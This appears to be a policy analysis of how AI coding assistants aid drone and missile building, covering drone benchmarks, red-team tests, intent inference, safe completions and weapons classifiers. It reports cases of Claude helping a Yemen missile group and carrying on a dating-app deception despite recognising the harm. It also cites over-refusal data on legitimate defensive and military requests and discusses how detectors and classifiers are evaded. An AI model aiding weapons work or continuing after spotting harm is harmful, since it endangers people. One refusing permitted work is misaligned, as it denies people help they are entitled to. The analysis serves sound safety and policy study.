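Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on most settings, although Mythos 5 was one of the two models the US government restricted in June 2026 over worries about hacking. The best model for hacking isn't necessarily the best for flight software, so a control that names particular models could easily miss the one most useful to a drone builder.

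### Following a person through an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested this question on real hardware. A small drone had to find a particular person in an office from a photograph and follow them. Both rescue teams and stalkers could use such software. The project involved no weapon, but finding and tracking are two of the six steps in the kill chain.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models, divided the job into five sub-tasks and simulated each in a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The model has to write software that maps the office from video, locates the drone on the map, flies it between rooms, picks out the right person and follows them. A model passes a sub-task if it does at least as well as the start-up's own team, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists and used coding agents. Because the team also had AI help, the benchmark can show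 that a model needs no human partner, but not how much AI adds to what people could do without it.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers and kept the benchmark from Anthropic, which made it harder for the company to tune its models to the test. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, passing everything except mapping, where the best result was about 47% of the human team's. But its average over ten simulated runs was good enough on only three of the five sub-tasks.

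On the real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the human team's did, but it could not fly the drone from one room to another. Mistakes in the map caused mistakes in navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway.

Results on separate sub-tasks can overstate how well an assistant would do the whole job. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A human engineer who notices and corrects a faulty step can remove most of that loss.

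Anthropic and Andon Labs found that the models' average results were about six months behind their best ones. The average matters most if the software will run unchecked. But a person with a simulator can ask for ten versions, test them all and keep the best, so the models' best results are a better guide to what a weapons builder could obtain.

Mapping soon stopped being an obstacle. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass all of Drone-Bench (Bloj, 2026, *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*). Other companies' models have improved at a related skill, drawing floor plans from photographs of flats, which Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon equals the human score on that benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both rank above Fable 5.

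Passing five simulated sub-tasks is not the same as completing the mission on a real drone. The drones in Project Pilot also flew slowly, on a single office floor with a few people in it, and never outdoors in a crowd. Those conditions are very different from chasing someone who is trying to escape.

In August 2026, NBC News ran a similar story about a cheap drone that uses facial recognition to stalk a person through a house. It probably describes the same evaluation. OODA Loop's short summary of the story, *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, refers to a new evaluation of AI-written drone software and names Anthropic and OpenAI as makers of the models. But it doesn't name the evaluators, and the setting is a house, not an office. The drone also glides through doorways, which the human team's software could do but Fable 5's could not. Counting the story as additional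 evidence would be unwise until someone confirms that NBC covered a separate test.

### Writing the software or flying the drone

In all of these tests, the model writes a program and the program flies the drone. Andon Labs also tried having models choose each movement directly, such as going forward or turning. It explains in *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a LessWrong discussion of the benchmark, that this made the drone far too slow to follow anyone and that models were "really bad" at it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports a milder version of the problem in small open models, which navigated well but often failed to follow the required protocol or to stop correctly.

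For now, a model is more useful to a drone builder for writing flight software than for flying the drone. This help is harder for the provider to withdraw because the finished software, unlike the voice-controlled rifle, never needs to contact the provider again.

A finished program also suits a battlefield, where drones can't count on an internet connection. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that the most capable general-purpose models could probably fly a drone only by using computing power elsewhere, over a link an enemy can jam, while smaller models can run on board but do less. An army can avoid this choice by using a large model at headquarters to write a small program for the drone.

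### If autopilots and textbooks are already public

Some people argue that refusing such requests is pointless because the knowledge is public. Anyone can download ArduPilot or PX4, and university libraries have many textbooks on control. Should This Exist?'s *When your invention becomes a weapon* credits Chris Anderson, ArduPilot's co-founder, with helping to turn drones from a military technology into an everyday gadget. That success also makes it easy for combatants to turn the gadget back into a weapon, as Ukraine's security service did despite the developers' pledge.

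Holder, an aerospace autonomy engineer, makes the argument from experience. He wrote his own benchmark, also called DroneBench, whose four tasks include working out how an unfamiliar machine responds and training a model to steer from images. Claude models' scores rose from about 20% to 60% in three months, but Holder solved all four tasks himself, most of them in an hour or two. He considers the field "simply… not that hard" and thinks a sufficiently motivated attacker could have built such a system in 2022.

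Anthropic, by contrast, describes the expertise to write this kind of code as historically scarce and expensive. Anthropic and Holder disagree partly because they mean different code. Holder expects simple, well-known methods to keep handling most drone control, except for identifying targets and guiding a drone by camera, which are close to what the vehicle task required. The expertise for a task that takes a specialist two hours can also still be scarce, if there are few specialists and none of them will work for the group that needs one.

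The red team's results are better evidence against the argument. The simulated quadcopter came with flight firmware, so the team was testing what someone has to add to it. All five models had presumably learned from much the same textbooks and public code, but Sonnet 5 hit the parked vehicle on 5% of launches and Opus 5 on 80%. If public knowledge were enough, the scores would be much closer together. The higher-scoring models were better at applying that knowledge. They adapted code to a particular machine, and after a bad flight they found the fault and fixed it without breaking something else.

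Not all the useful software is public, either. According to a reporter's account in the AI Incident Database, Ukrainian drones with autonomous functions often run on cheap off-the-shelf computers, but use proprietary software trained on large data sets. Holder suggests that models are worse at drone control than at web pages because typical drone code sits in restricted repositories at defence companies such as Lockheed Martin. This weakens his essay's claim that the knowledge needed amounts to a few hundred lines of well-documented code. That much code may be enough to fly a drone to a point on a map, but not to get it through jamming to a moving vehicle.

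The missile group in northern Yemen could have downloaded an autopilot without anyone's help. It went to Claude for the labour of adapting one, and returned after a launch that apparently failed. Burke, whose AI-written control station took two weeks, expects the number of things people can build with robots to depend in future on AI capacity, not on hours of human work. That is an enthusiast's forecast from one civilian project, but if it is even partly right, the labour that once limited weapons projects will also become easy to get.

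The argument that the information is already public is therefore sound for explanations but weak for engineering work. A provider achieves little by refusing to explain how an autopilot holds its height. If it refuses to adapt and debug the autopilot for a weapon, the user has to do that work or find someone who can. The work would take an engineer like Holder an evening, but the refusal could end a project that has no engineer.

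### The open-weight alternative

When a coding assistant refuses, a rival model is a better substitute than a textbook because it also does the work. In September 2026, one such rival, Kimi K3, was poor at hitting vehicles and easily misled by false GPS signals, but it dropped 83% of its loads close enough to a still target. It managed 53% against a slowly moving target, well ahead of Sonnet 5 and not hopelessly behind the leaders.

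The gap between K3 and the best closed models varies too much by task to describe with a single figure. In another of the red team's tests, models estimated where people lived from a week of their posts. K3's median error was 26.4 km, compared with 20.1 km for the best model. When the models had to locate photographs, K3 was off by 385 km and Mythos Preview by 37 km. On the floor-plan benchmark, K3 ranks just below Opus 5, which easily beat it at hitting vehicles.

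Raw scores also don't measure availability. Someone running K3 on their own machines has no account to lose, unlike the Yemen group. They can also keep trying for months, whereas the red team stopped each trial after 12 or 15 launches. A patient engineer may find a weaker model that is always available more useful than a stronger one that keeps refusing.

Anthropic says the weaker models fell short mostly because of mistakes that a human partner could help fix. If so, a good engineer working with K3 could do much better than K3 did alone. Refusals by the leading providers would then mainly hinder people who can't correct K3's errors, including most novices and some armed groups.

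The company warns that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety", and expects it to close. It has an interest in saying so, because it sells closed models and uses the same results to argue for limits on China's access to chips. But its published figures hardly support alarm, since they show K3 failing nearly all of the harder settings. The prediction is also plausible, because the leading models went from partly to fully solving Drone-Bench within months, and nothing about the work suggests that open-weight developers can't follow.

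### What software cannot supply

A coding assistant can't machine a fin, buy an engine or find somewhere to launch a rocket. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, and accepts that nothing replaces hardware tests for a weapon that has to work in battle. Smith's experience fits this, since he spent far longer on the hardware than on the software.

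Assistants can help somewhat with procurement, as Claude did when it wrote emails to suppliers for the Moscow procurement manager. But a group under an arms embargo still needs smugglers to get controlled parts through customs.

The simulations obscure the limits on flight testing more than any other constraint. A model in the red team's tests could crash 12 simulated drones at no cost. A hobbyist could perhaps afford to lose several cheap quadcopters. A missile group loses a rocket each time, along with the weeks spent building it, and the wreckage may provide less information than the complete flight records the models received. The red team's tests are therefore a much better guide to small drones than to missiles. However, a good simulator is worth more to a missile group than to a hobbyist, because every fault found on the ground can save a rocket.

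Even states with factories and years of combat experience have trouble making autonomous weapons reliable. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of an experimental Russian drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded before reaching them. The explosion killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

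The attack failed as an engineering test, but it is a reason not to take much comfort from low hit rates, because a weapon that misses its target can still kill people nearby. An attacker who doesn't care who dies needs much less accuracy than the red team's scoring required.

### Are the simulations a floor or an overestimate?

Anthropic calls its results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without internet access, a library of complete solutions or a person studying the flight records. A real weapons builder could have all three. Real drones can also carry better cameras than the simulated one.

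The tests were probably too easy as well. The simulated scenery was much simpler than a real street. The team marked the vehicle for the model at the start and described roughly how it would move. The records from each flight were complete, and no motor wore out or wire came loose. Such differences between simulation and reality can matter a lot. In Project Pilot, Fable 5 passed navigation in simulation but couldn't fly the real drone from room to room.

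Both views can be right. The simulation scores are probably a lower bound on the quality of software that a competent person could write with these models, but they probably overestimate how often that software would hit a target outdoors on its first real flights. A group that can keep testing will close some of the gap between simulated and real performance, but without that testing, good simulation scores may mean very little.

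The red team's results are also better read as a minimum because it tested models that were available in September, and stronger ones came out before the end of the year. Holder wrote that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't design a drone controller from start to finish, but that the next generation might do all his tasks easily. By September, GPT-6 Astra had outperformed an AI-assisted team on a harder set of tasks.

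### Who gains most

A weapon needs both working software and working hardware, so help with one is of little use without the other. If the two succeed independently, the chance of a working weapon is the chance that the software works multiplied by the chance that the hardware works. The invented numbers below show how much the same assistant's contribution can vary.

| Builder | Chance of working hardware | Chance of working software, without and with AI | Chance of a weapon, without and with AI | Uplift |
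|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 10%, then 80% | 0.5%, then 4% | 3.5 points |
| Armed group with a workshop | 60% | 10%, then 80% | 6%, then 48% | 42 points |
| State arms programme | 95% | 95%, then 98% | About 90%, then 93% | About 3 points |

On these assumptions, the group with a workshop but no programmers gains by far the most. The Yemen group was probably in this position, while the Russia-based freelancers probably were not.

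The novice's small uplift is still an eightfold increase, and there are many more novices than armed groups. If thousands of people tried, a 4% success rate would be a serious problem for the police. Holder is less worried about novices because one drone can't cause the almost unlimited harm that an engineered disease could. That is a fair reason to treat biology more strictly, but one drone would still be enough to kill a politician or a trial witness.

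States usually succeed eventually, so the help they get from coding assistants is better measured by speed and volume than by the chance of success. Anthropic expects AI to help states that are short of engineers and analysts, and the 200-page anti-torpedo proposal would otherwise have occupied several of them. The gain could be large for a country with many weapons projects and few people to staff them. But refusals hinder states less than any other users, because states can hire engineers, run open-weight models on their own networks or train a model for the purpose.

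This ranking depends on hardware remaining difficult. The assistants that Smith used were bad at diagnosing his wiring, and Anthropic says researchers still need to find out whether AI models help people overcome material constraints. If better assistants raised the novice's chance of getting the hardware to work from 5% to 30%, the chance of a weapon would rise from 4% to 24%, even if the code got no better. A test of whether beginners can assemble and repair a harmless drone with an assistant's help would therefore reveal more about the danger from novices than another test of flight software.

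## Judging the purpose behind a request

Coding assistants probably make the most difference to groups that can build hardware but have few programmers. A provider would like to refuse such a group's requests for missile guidance code while still helping survey companies that need much the same code. The most direct way to do so is intent inference, which means estimating the user's purpose and helping or refusing accordingly. A model can do this itself, and human investigators do it more slowly by reading through a suspicious account.

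Four kinds of evidence can help show the purpose behind a request. The wording of the request is always available, but the user controls it completely. Project files are harder to disguise because the software needs them to work. Russia-based drone freelancers, for instance, trained their vision model on combat footage from Ukraine. An account's history may include earlier refusals or a sudden change of subject. Outside intelligence is whatever the provider learns elsewhere, such as who runs an institute named in a document.

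The last two are mostly available to the provider, not to the model in the conversation, and they can change how one interprets the others. In the virus case from May 2026, Anthropic investigated because the grant application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

### Why purpose seems the right thing to judge

The argument for inferring intent has three premises: a hostile purpose is what makes helping wrong, people with such a purpose leave traces of it, and models can detect those traces. If all three were true, a provider could stop weapons builders without restricting anyone else, which neither a ban on a subject nor an identity check can guarantee.

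The first premise fits how people ordinarily judge each other. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife has done nothing wrong, unless the customer has just announced a plan to stab someone. But a design can cause harm that the person who asked for it never intended. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a user who wants help increasing a drone's range and payload, and says it will carry medical supplies to remote villages after disasters. In the scenario, the risk of helping in full is that other people will find the design and copy it for harmful purposes. This could happen even if the user is honest, as ArduPilot's developers discovered.

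Purpose still matters despite this objection, since a provider that knows a user is building a missile should refuse to help. But the objection means that even a provider that knew every user's intentions might want to withhold some kinds of help.

In the same scenario, the assistant could make more modest use of the stated purpose by designing for what relief flights need, such as reliability in bad weather and accurate positioning, instead of maximum range and payload, and telling the user why. It would then not have to decide whether the story is true. An honest user would get a less capable drone and might feel that the assistant doubts them. The limits on range and payload would also apply to a dishonest user, who would still get a drone that flies accurately in bad weather, which is useful in a weapon too.

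### The traces a purpose leaves

Weapons projects often leave traces of their purpose, like the 2,000 km range that the group in northern Yemen gave for its missile. But sometimes the purpose doesn't show in anything the model receives. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. The deception was in the advertising and the payment system, so no single conversation revealed it. Similarly, when someone asks a coding assistant for a module to keep an aircraft level, the request may not reveal what the aircraft is for.

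Some requests may have no hidden purpose. Another researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom components, declaring that the aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines. The atlas also covered substances that act on targets involved in paralysis. The researcher may have wanted only the medicines, while the state programme that supported the work may have had other plans, or none yet. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use areas it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", and wants to rely more on evidence about accounts and institutions. It wrote this about biology, but the reasoning applies at least as well to control software.

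A user's institution is also limited evidence of purpose. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider that treated the affiliation as proof of a hostile purpose would have been wrong about most of these efforts.

Traces also come disproportionately from careless people, since more capable users tend to hide their intent, as Anthropic argues about biology. The builders who get through are therefore more likely to be careful. Suppose 100 weapons builders use an assistant, 80 careless and 20 careful, and the provider stops 90% of the careless builders but only 10% of the careful ones. It stops 74 in all, but 18 of the 26 who get through are careful, so the careful share rises from 20% to 69%.

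The provider's records would make most misusers look careless, since 72 of the 74 people it caught were. Training its next detector on those records would mainly make it better at catching careless users. Researchers' test sets tend to have a similar bias, because their malicious prompts usually state or strongly imply the harmful aim. A detector can score well on such prompts and still miss users who state a harmless aim.

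Stopping careless users is still worthwhile. People who are careless about what they type may be competent engineers, and the Yemen group got as far as a launch. Hiding a purpose also takes time and makes it harder to get help when something breaks.

### Whether models can read the traces

Some evidence suggests that models can learn to infer the purpose of a request. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), researchers trained safety classifiers to summarise the user's goal before labelling a prompt harmful or safe, which improved the labels. But recognising a harmful goal doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models refused harmful aims much more reliably when the aims were explicit than when the models had to infer them. In the dating-app case, Claude's own reasoning identified the harm in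 a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, but Claude carried on in character anyway.

Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models tend to settle on one reading of an unclear request without telling the user. They trained models to list the possible readings, each with its own answer. This works when the user's meaning is unclear, but it would help much less with flight code, where the request is usually clear and only the purpose is in doubt.

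Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the effect of telling a model to be more careful. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer sets before a conversation begins. A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them or readier to refuse anything, so they measured these two effects separately.

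A model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones can be measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often has a d′ of 0. Its general readiness to refuse is measured by c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

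Instructions mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 when the prompt told models to answer directly and 0.302 when it told them to prioritise refusing unsafe requests, and it moved in that direction for all 13 models. The effect on d′ was much smaller and varied from model to model. More precise instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement. The choice of model mattered far more, so a provider that wants better judgement probably has to train for it. (The three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each answered only about 30 of the requests, so the finding is less certain for them.)

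The d′ scores can also be used to estimate how many safe requests a system would refuse if it caught nearly all unsafe ones. The models averaged 2.46 when instructed to answer directly. On the bell-curve model, a system with that score that refused 95% of unsafe requests would also refuse about 21% of safe ones. That share would be lower in ordinary traffic, because the safe requests in this test resembled unsafe ones, but many requests for flight code also resemble weapons work.

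### Rare weapons builders and frequent false alarms

Even a far better detector would mostly flag harmless requests, because weapons requests are presumably rare. Nobody knows the true share, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is for weapons design, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are for weapons design. The detector flags 95 of them and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 1 in 1,050 flagged requests is for weapons design.

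More evidence can improve these odds. Each independent signal multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a weapons builder is to produce the signal than anyone else. Twenty weak signals, such as an unusual test condition or a sign-up through a rented server, each with a ratio of 1.3, would together raise the odds about 190-fold (1.3²⁰), to roughly 1 in 530. If the provider then found one signal with a ratio of 1,000, the probability that the user is a weapons builder would rise to about 66%.

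| Evidence about a request | Odds multiplied by | Chance that it serves a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A flag from the detector | 95 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Twenty independent weak signals | 190 | About 1 in 530 |
| Twenty independent weak signals and one strong one | 190,000 | About 66% |
| Twenty weak signals worth only five, and one strong one | 3,700 | About 4% |

The last row is more realistic because real signals are not independent. A user who asks about fins is also more likely to ask about wind, launch dates and a flight computer, since building a rocket involves all of them. A student rocketry club would ask about all four. Once the provider knows that the user builds rockets, the later signals add little, and multiplying them as if they were independent counts the same fact many times. If the twenty signals contain only as much information as five independent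 ones, the final probability falls from 66% to about 4%.

Strong signals are also hard to find. If half of all weapons builders show a signal, it can be 1,000 times more common among them than among other users only if at most 1 in 2,000 other users show it. A set of target categories that includes "enemy" might qualify, although game developers use that word constantly. A careful user who learns that the provider looks for a particular signal will try to remove it, which makes it weaker evidence.

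A provider could get a larger share of its flags right by looking only where weapons builders are more common. If 1 in 1,000 requests for flight-control code served a weapon, the same detector would be right about once in 12 flags. It would probably do worse than that, though, because innocent users in that group look much more like weapons builders, and it would wrongly flag more than 1% of them.

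How accurate a provider's flags need to be depends on what the provider does with them. A flag that is right once in 1,050 times can't justify banning anyone, but it may be accurate enough to have a larger model compare the request with the user's earlier ones, which is the idea behind stateful monitoring. Even if 66% of flags were right, a third of the people flagged would be innocent, so a flag would be a good reason for a human to review the account but a poor reason to report its owner to the police.

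### How often models refuse legitimate work

False alarms already affect people whose work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in a US competition. Three models refused or gave evasive answers to an average of 12.2% of these requests. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack.

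The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that included a claim of permission and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claims from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with people trying to trick them. This suspicion, though understandable, undermines intent inference, because honest users who are refused more often when they explain themselves will stop explaining. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

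*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that current models have nearly solved the older public tests of over-refusal, which consist of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The paper counts blocks by a provider's classifier separately from refusals by the model itself. This matters for judging intent because better judgement in the model won't help a user if a separate filter blocks their harmless request.

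A low refusal rate isn't proof of good judgement, since a model that refuses nothing has no false alarms. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 biology requests in matched groups of three. Each group applied the same protein-design task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

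To measure judgement, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dual-use requests. But the test measures whether a model recognises a dangerous subject. The user's apparent purpose varied little, so a model could score well without inferring intent.

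The studies closest to weapons concern military questions, and their results look contradictory. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions written by US Army veterans. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of them, Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1% and DeepSeek R1 25.8%. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on military rules and doctrine, Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1%.

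The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for a company that develops military models, asked the veterans for realistic questions that a model might refuse as unsafe, so their figures don't show how often models would refuse soldiers in ordinary use. It is also debatable whether all of these refusals were mistakes. The questions were legitimate because soldiers were asking them, and the models couldn't check who was asking.

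None of this research tests weapons engineering with a coding assistant. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of test prompts for coding models, all of which concern malicious programs such as malware. Malware is easier to judge in one respect, because the harm is often visible in what the program does to a computer. The relief-drone scenario involves engineering, but it is a single design dilemma. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can tell the flight code of a survey drone from that of an attack drone, or of how many legitimate drone companies it would refuse to help while trying to do so.

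### Judging the answer instead of the user

Because purpose is hard to judge, a model could give it less weight. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduces this approach with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb. Refusal training, the older method, taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want.

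In the accompanying technical paper, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how fragile this was. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the same information about igniting pyrotechnic material in two different wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other. Matt Smith's assistants were similarly sensitive to how he described his drone.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions". The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests something safer. It is then trained on further prompts while two other models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is the product of the scores, h × s, so the model learns to help as much as it safely can. To use invented scores, a detailed answer that would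 help someone build a bomb might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

OpenAI considers an answer unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", which means it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Intent matters only when a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else. This rule has the same selection effect, since it applies only to people who announce their plans.

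Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Its failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's response more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

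GPT-5 was a stronger model in other ways, so the training method can't account for all of the improvement. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, a modest gain over the other version's 87%, and again found it more helpful, by a considerable margin of 53% to 30%. OpenAI's automated graders found that it did slightly worse in one category, malicious requests about illegal acts, though the additional failures were probably minor.

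Later work has questioned how safe general answers are. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. On the dual-use versions, answers that stayed on the risky topic but left out practical steps were still unsafe surprisingly often, because they could reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Small changes in wording could also move a model from a safe answer to an unsafe one, the problem safe completions were supposed to reduce.

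Weapons and physical harm were among the areas where models behaved most consistently in this test, but troubleshooting was among the weaker types of task. That weakness is a concern for missile work, since the Yemen group came back for troubleshooting help after its launch. The rankings deserve some caution because GPT-5.4, which generated the prompts, came first for safe and helpful answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the answers, tied for second.

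The results on military questions suggest that models don't always take the middle course. GPT-5.2, a successor to the first model with safe completions, gave vague or evasive answers to only 0.6% of the veterans' questions and refused nearly all the rest. FitzGerald and colleagues may have counted some partial answers as refusals, because a safe completion can begin with an apology and then offer useful alternatives.

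Safe completions are also harder to apply to code than to explanations. A model can explain in general terms how a drone follows an object, but a program that does this is only useful to the film-maker if it works, and a working program is also useful to the weapons builder. The model could leave out the functions that matter most to a weapon, but someone would first have to decide which functions those are and whether to withhold them from everyone who asks.

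## Restricting the capability whatever the purpose

Capability-level control restricts a kind of help for everyone, or for everyone without special clearance, whatever purpose they state. The provider decides in advance which kinds of help to refuse, so it doesn't have to judge users' intentions. For example, a coding assistant that never writes software to steer a drone into a vehicle will refuse even a user who claims to be a film-maker. A more convincing lie won't change the result, whereas it can when the assistant tries to infer intent. Export lists apply the same idea, requiring a licence for a large enough rocket even if it carries only instruments.

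Providers can ban topics in their usage policies, run classifiers on requests and answers, leave sensitive work to weaker models, or remove knowledge from a model during training. A policy alone doesn't stop anyone willing to break it, so it needs technical controls to enforce it.

### What the usage policies forbid

The "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans, among other things, developing "software or components for the testing or operation of weapons", including targeting and fire control, and putting weapons on drones. It also covers retrofitted hardware, so it applies to a hobbyist who arms a camera drone as well as to a missile engineer.

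The wording is recent. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the version in force since November 12 mostly clarifies existing rules and adds examples based partly on the weapons projects in the company's threat report. The earlier text, archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), referred more generally to "weaponization and delivery processes". The missile group in northern Yemen would have violated either version. More specific wording is unlikely to deter such a group, but it may help the people who decide what a classifier should block.

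OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are shorter and forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Both companies can agree to exceptions with particular customers, such as government agencies.

Apart from those exceptions, both policies ban weapons work whatever the user's reasons. But they don't ban flight control work, so someone still has to recognise that the work is for a weapon, and a good cover story can prevent that.

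Another of Anthropic's rules comes closer to applying regardless of purpose. If Claude controls equipment capable of high-risk physical actions, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. The rule covers factory arms as well as drones. However, it seems to be about live control, so it would do little about a program that Claude wrote and the user now runs without Claude.

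Anthropic also tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Its classifiers therefore block some requests that its policy allows, including some from legitimate engineers.

### How a two-stage classifier works

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design developed mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical agents. Staff then generate artificial examples of permitted and prohibited conversations for each rule and train classifiers on them.

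The first version checked requests and answers separately. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

The newer version has two stages. While Claude reads a request and writes an answer, it produces long lists of numbers called internal states. A simple program called a probe checks these numbers for patterns associated with harmful content, which takes very little extra computation because Claude has already produced them. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the classifier's result with a probe's to decide whether to block the exchange.

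An example with invented figures shows how the probe saves compute. Suppose the larger classifier adds 25% to the compute used for any exchange it reads. If it reads only the 3% of exchanges that the probe flags, it adds 0.75% to the total. The probe can be oversensitive because users never see its flags. If the larger classifier confirms the flag on one in 60 of the harmless exchanges it receives, the system refuses 0.05% of all harmless exchanges.

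Anthropic's real results are similar. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat it. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked across many different queries.

The refusal rate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about anything close to weapons work. Suppose engineers who write flight code send 0.1% of all harmless requests and receive all of the mistaken refusals. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that half of their requests were refused. This case is extreme, but the engineers can't rule it out if the provider publishes only the average.

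### The weapons classifiers of September 2026

After finding people misusing Claude to work on weapons and high-yield explosives, Anthropic built new classifiers to detect and block such work, and announced them in its September threat report. The company's red team had conceded that the classifiers would be imperfect, but argued in the report on its drone tests that it was better "to implement something and iterate on it" than to leave the risk alone.

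That is reasonable if the company can measure the mistakes and correct them. But neither announcement included an error rate for weapons work that gets through or civilian work that is wrongly blocked. Anthropic also didn't say whether the new classifiers use the two-stage design, so the 0.05% figure may not apply to them.

It is unclear how many drone, robotics and aerospace developers the classifiers have blocked by mistake. Some civilian drone work still gets through. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes connecting Claude to a small camera drone, with possible future uses in rescue, delivery and farming. But that drone flies itself and accepts simple movement commands, so the project needed little of the engineering that a weapons classifier is meant to detect. A company writing its own flight-control software would be a much better test of whether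 the classifiers block civilian work.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models from ten developers respond to 542 prompts written by specialists. The specialists sorted the prompts into topics that providers should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and benign or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026, but 57% in early November.

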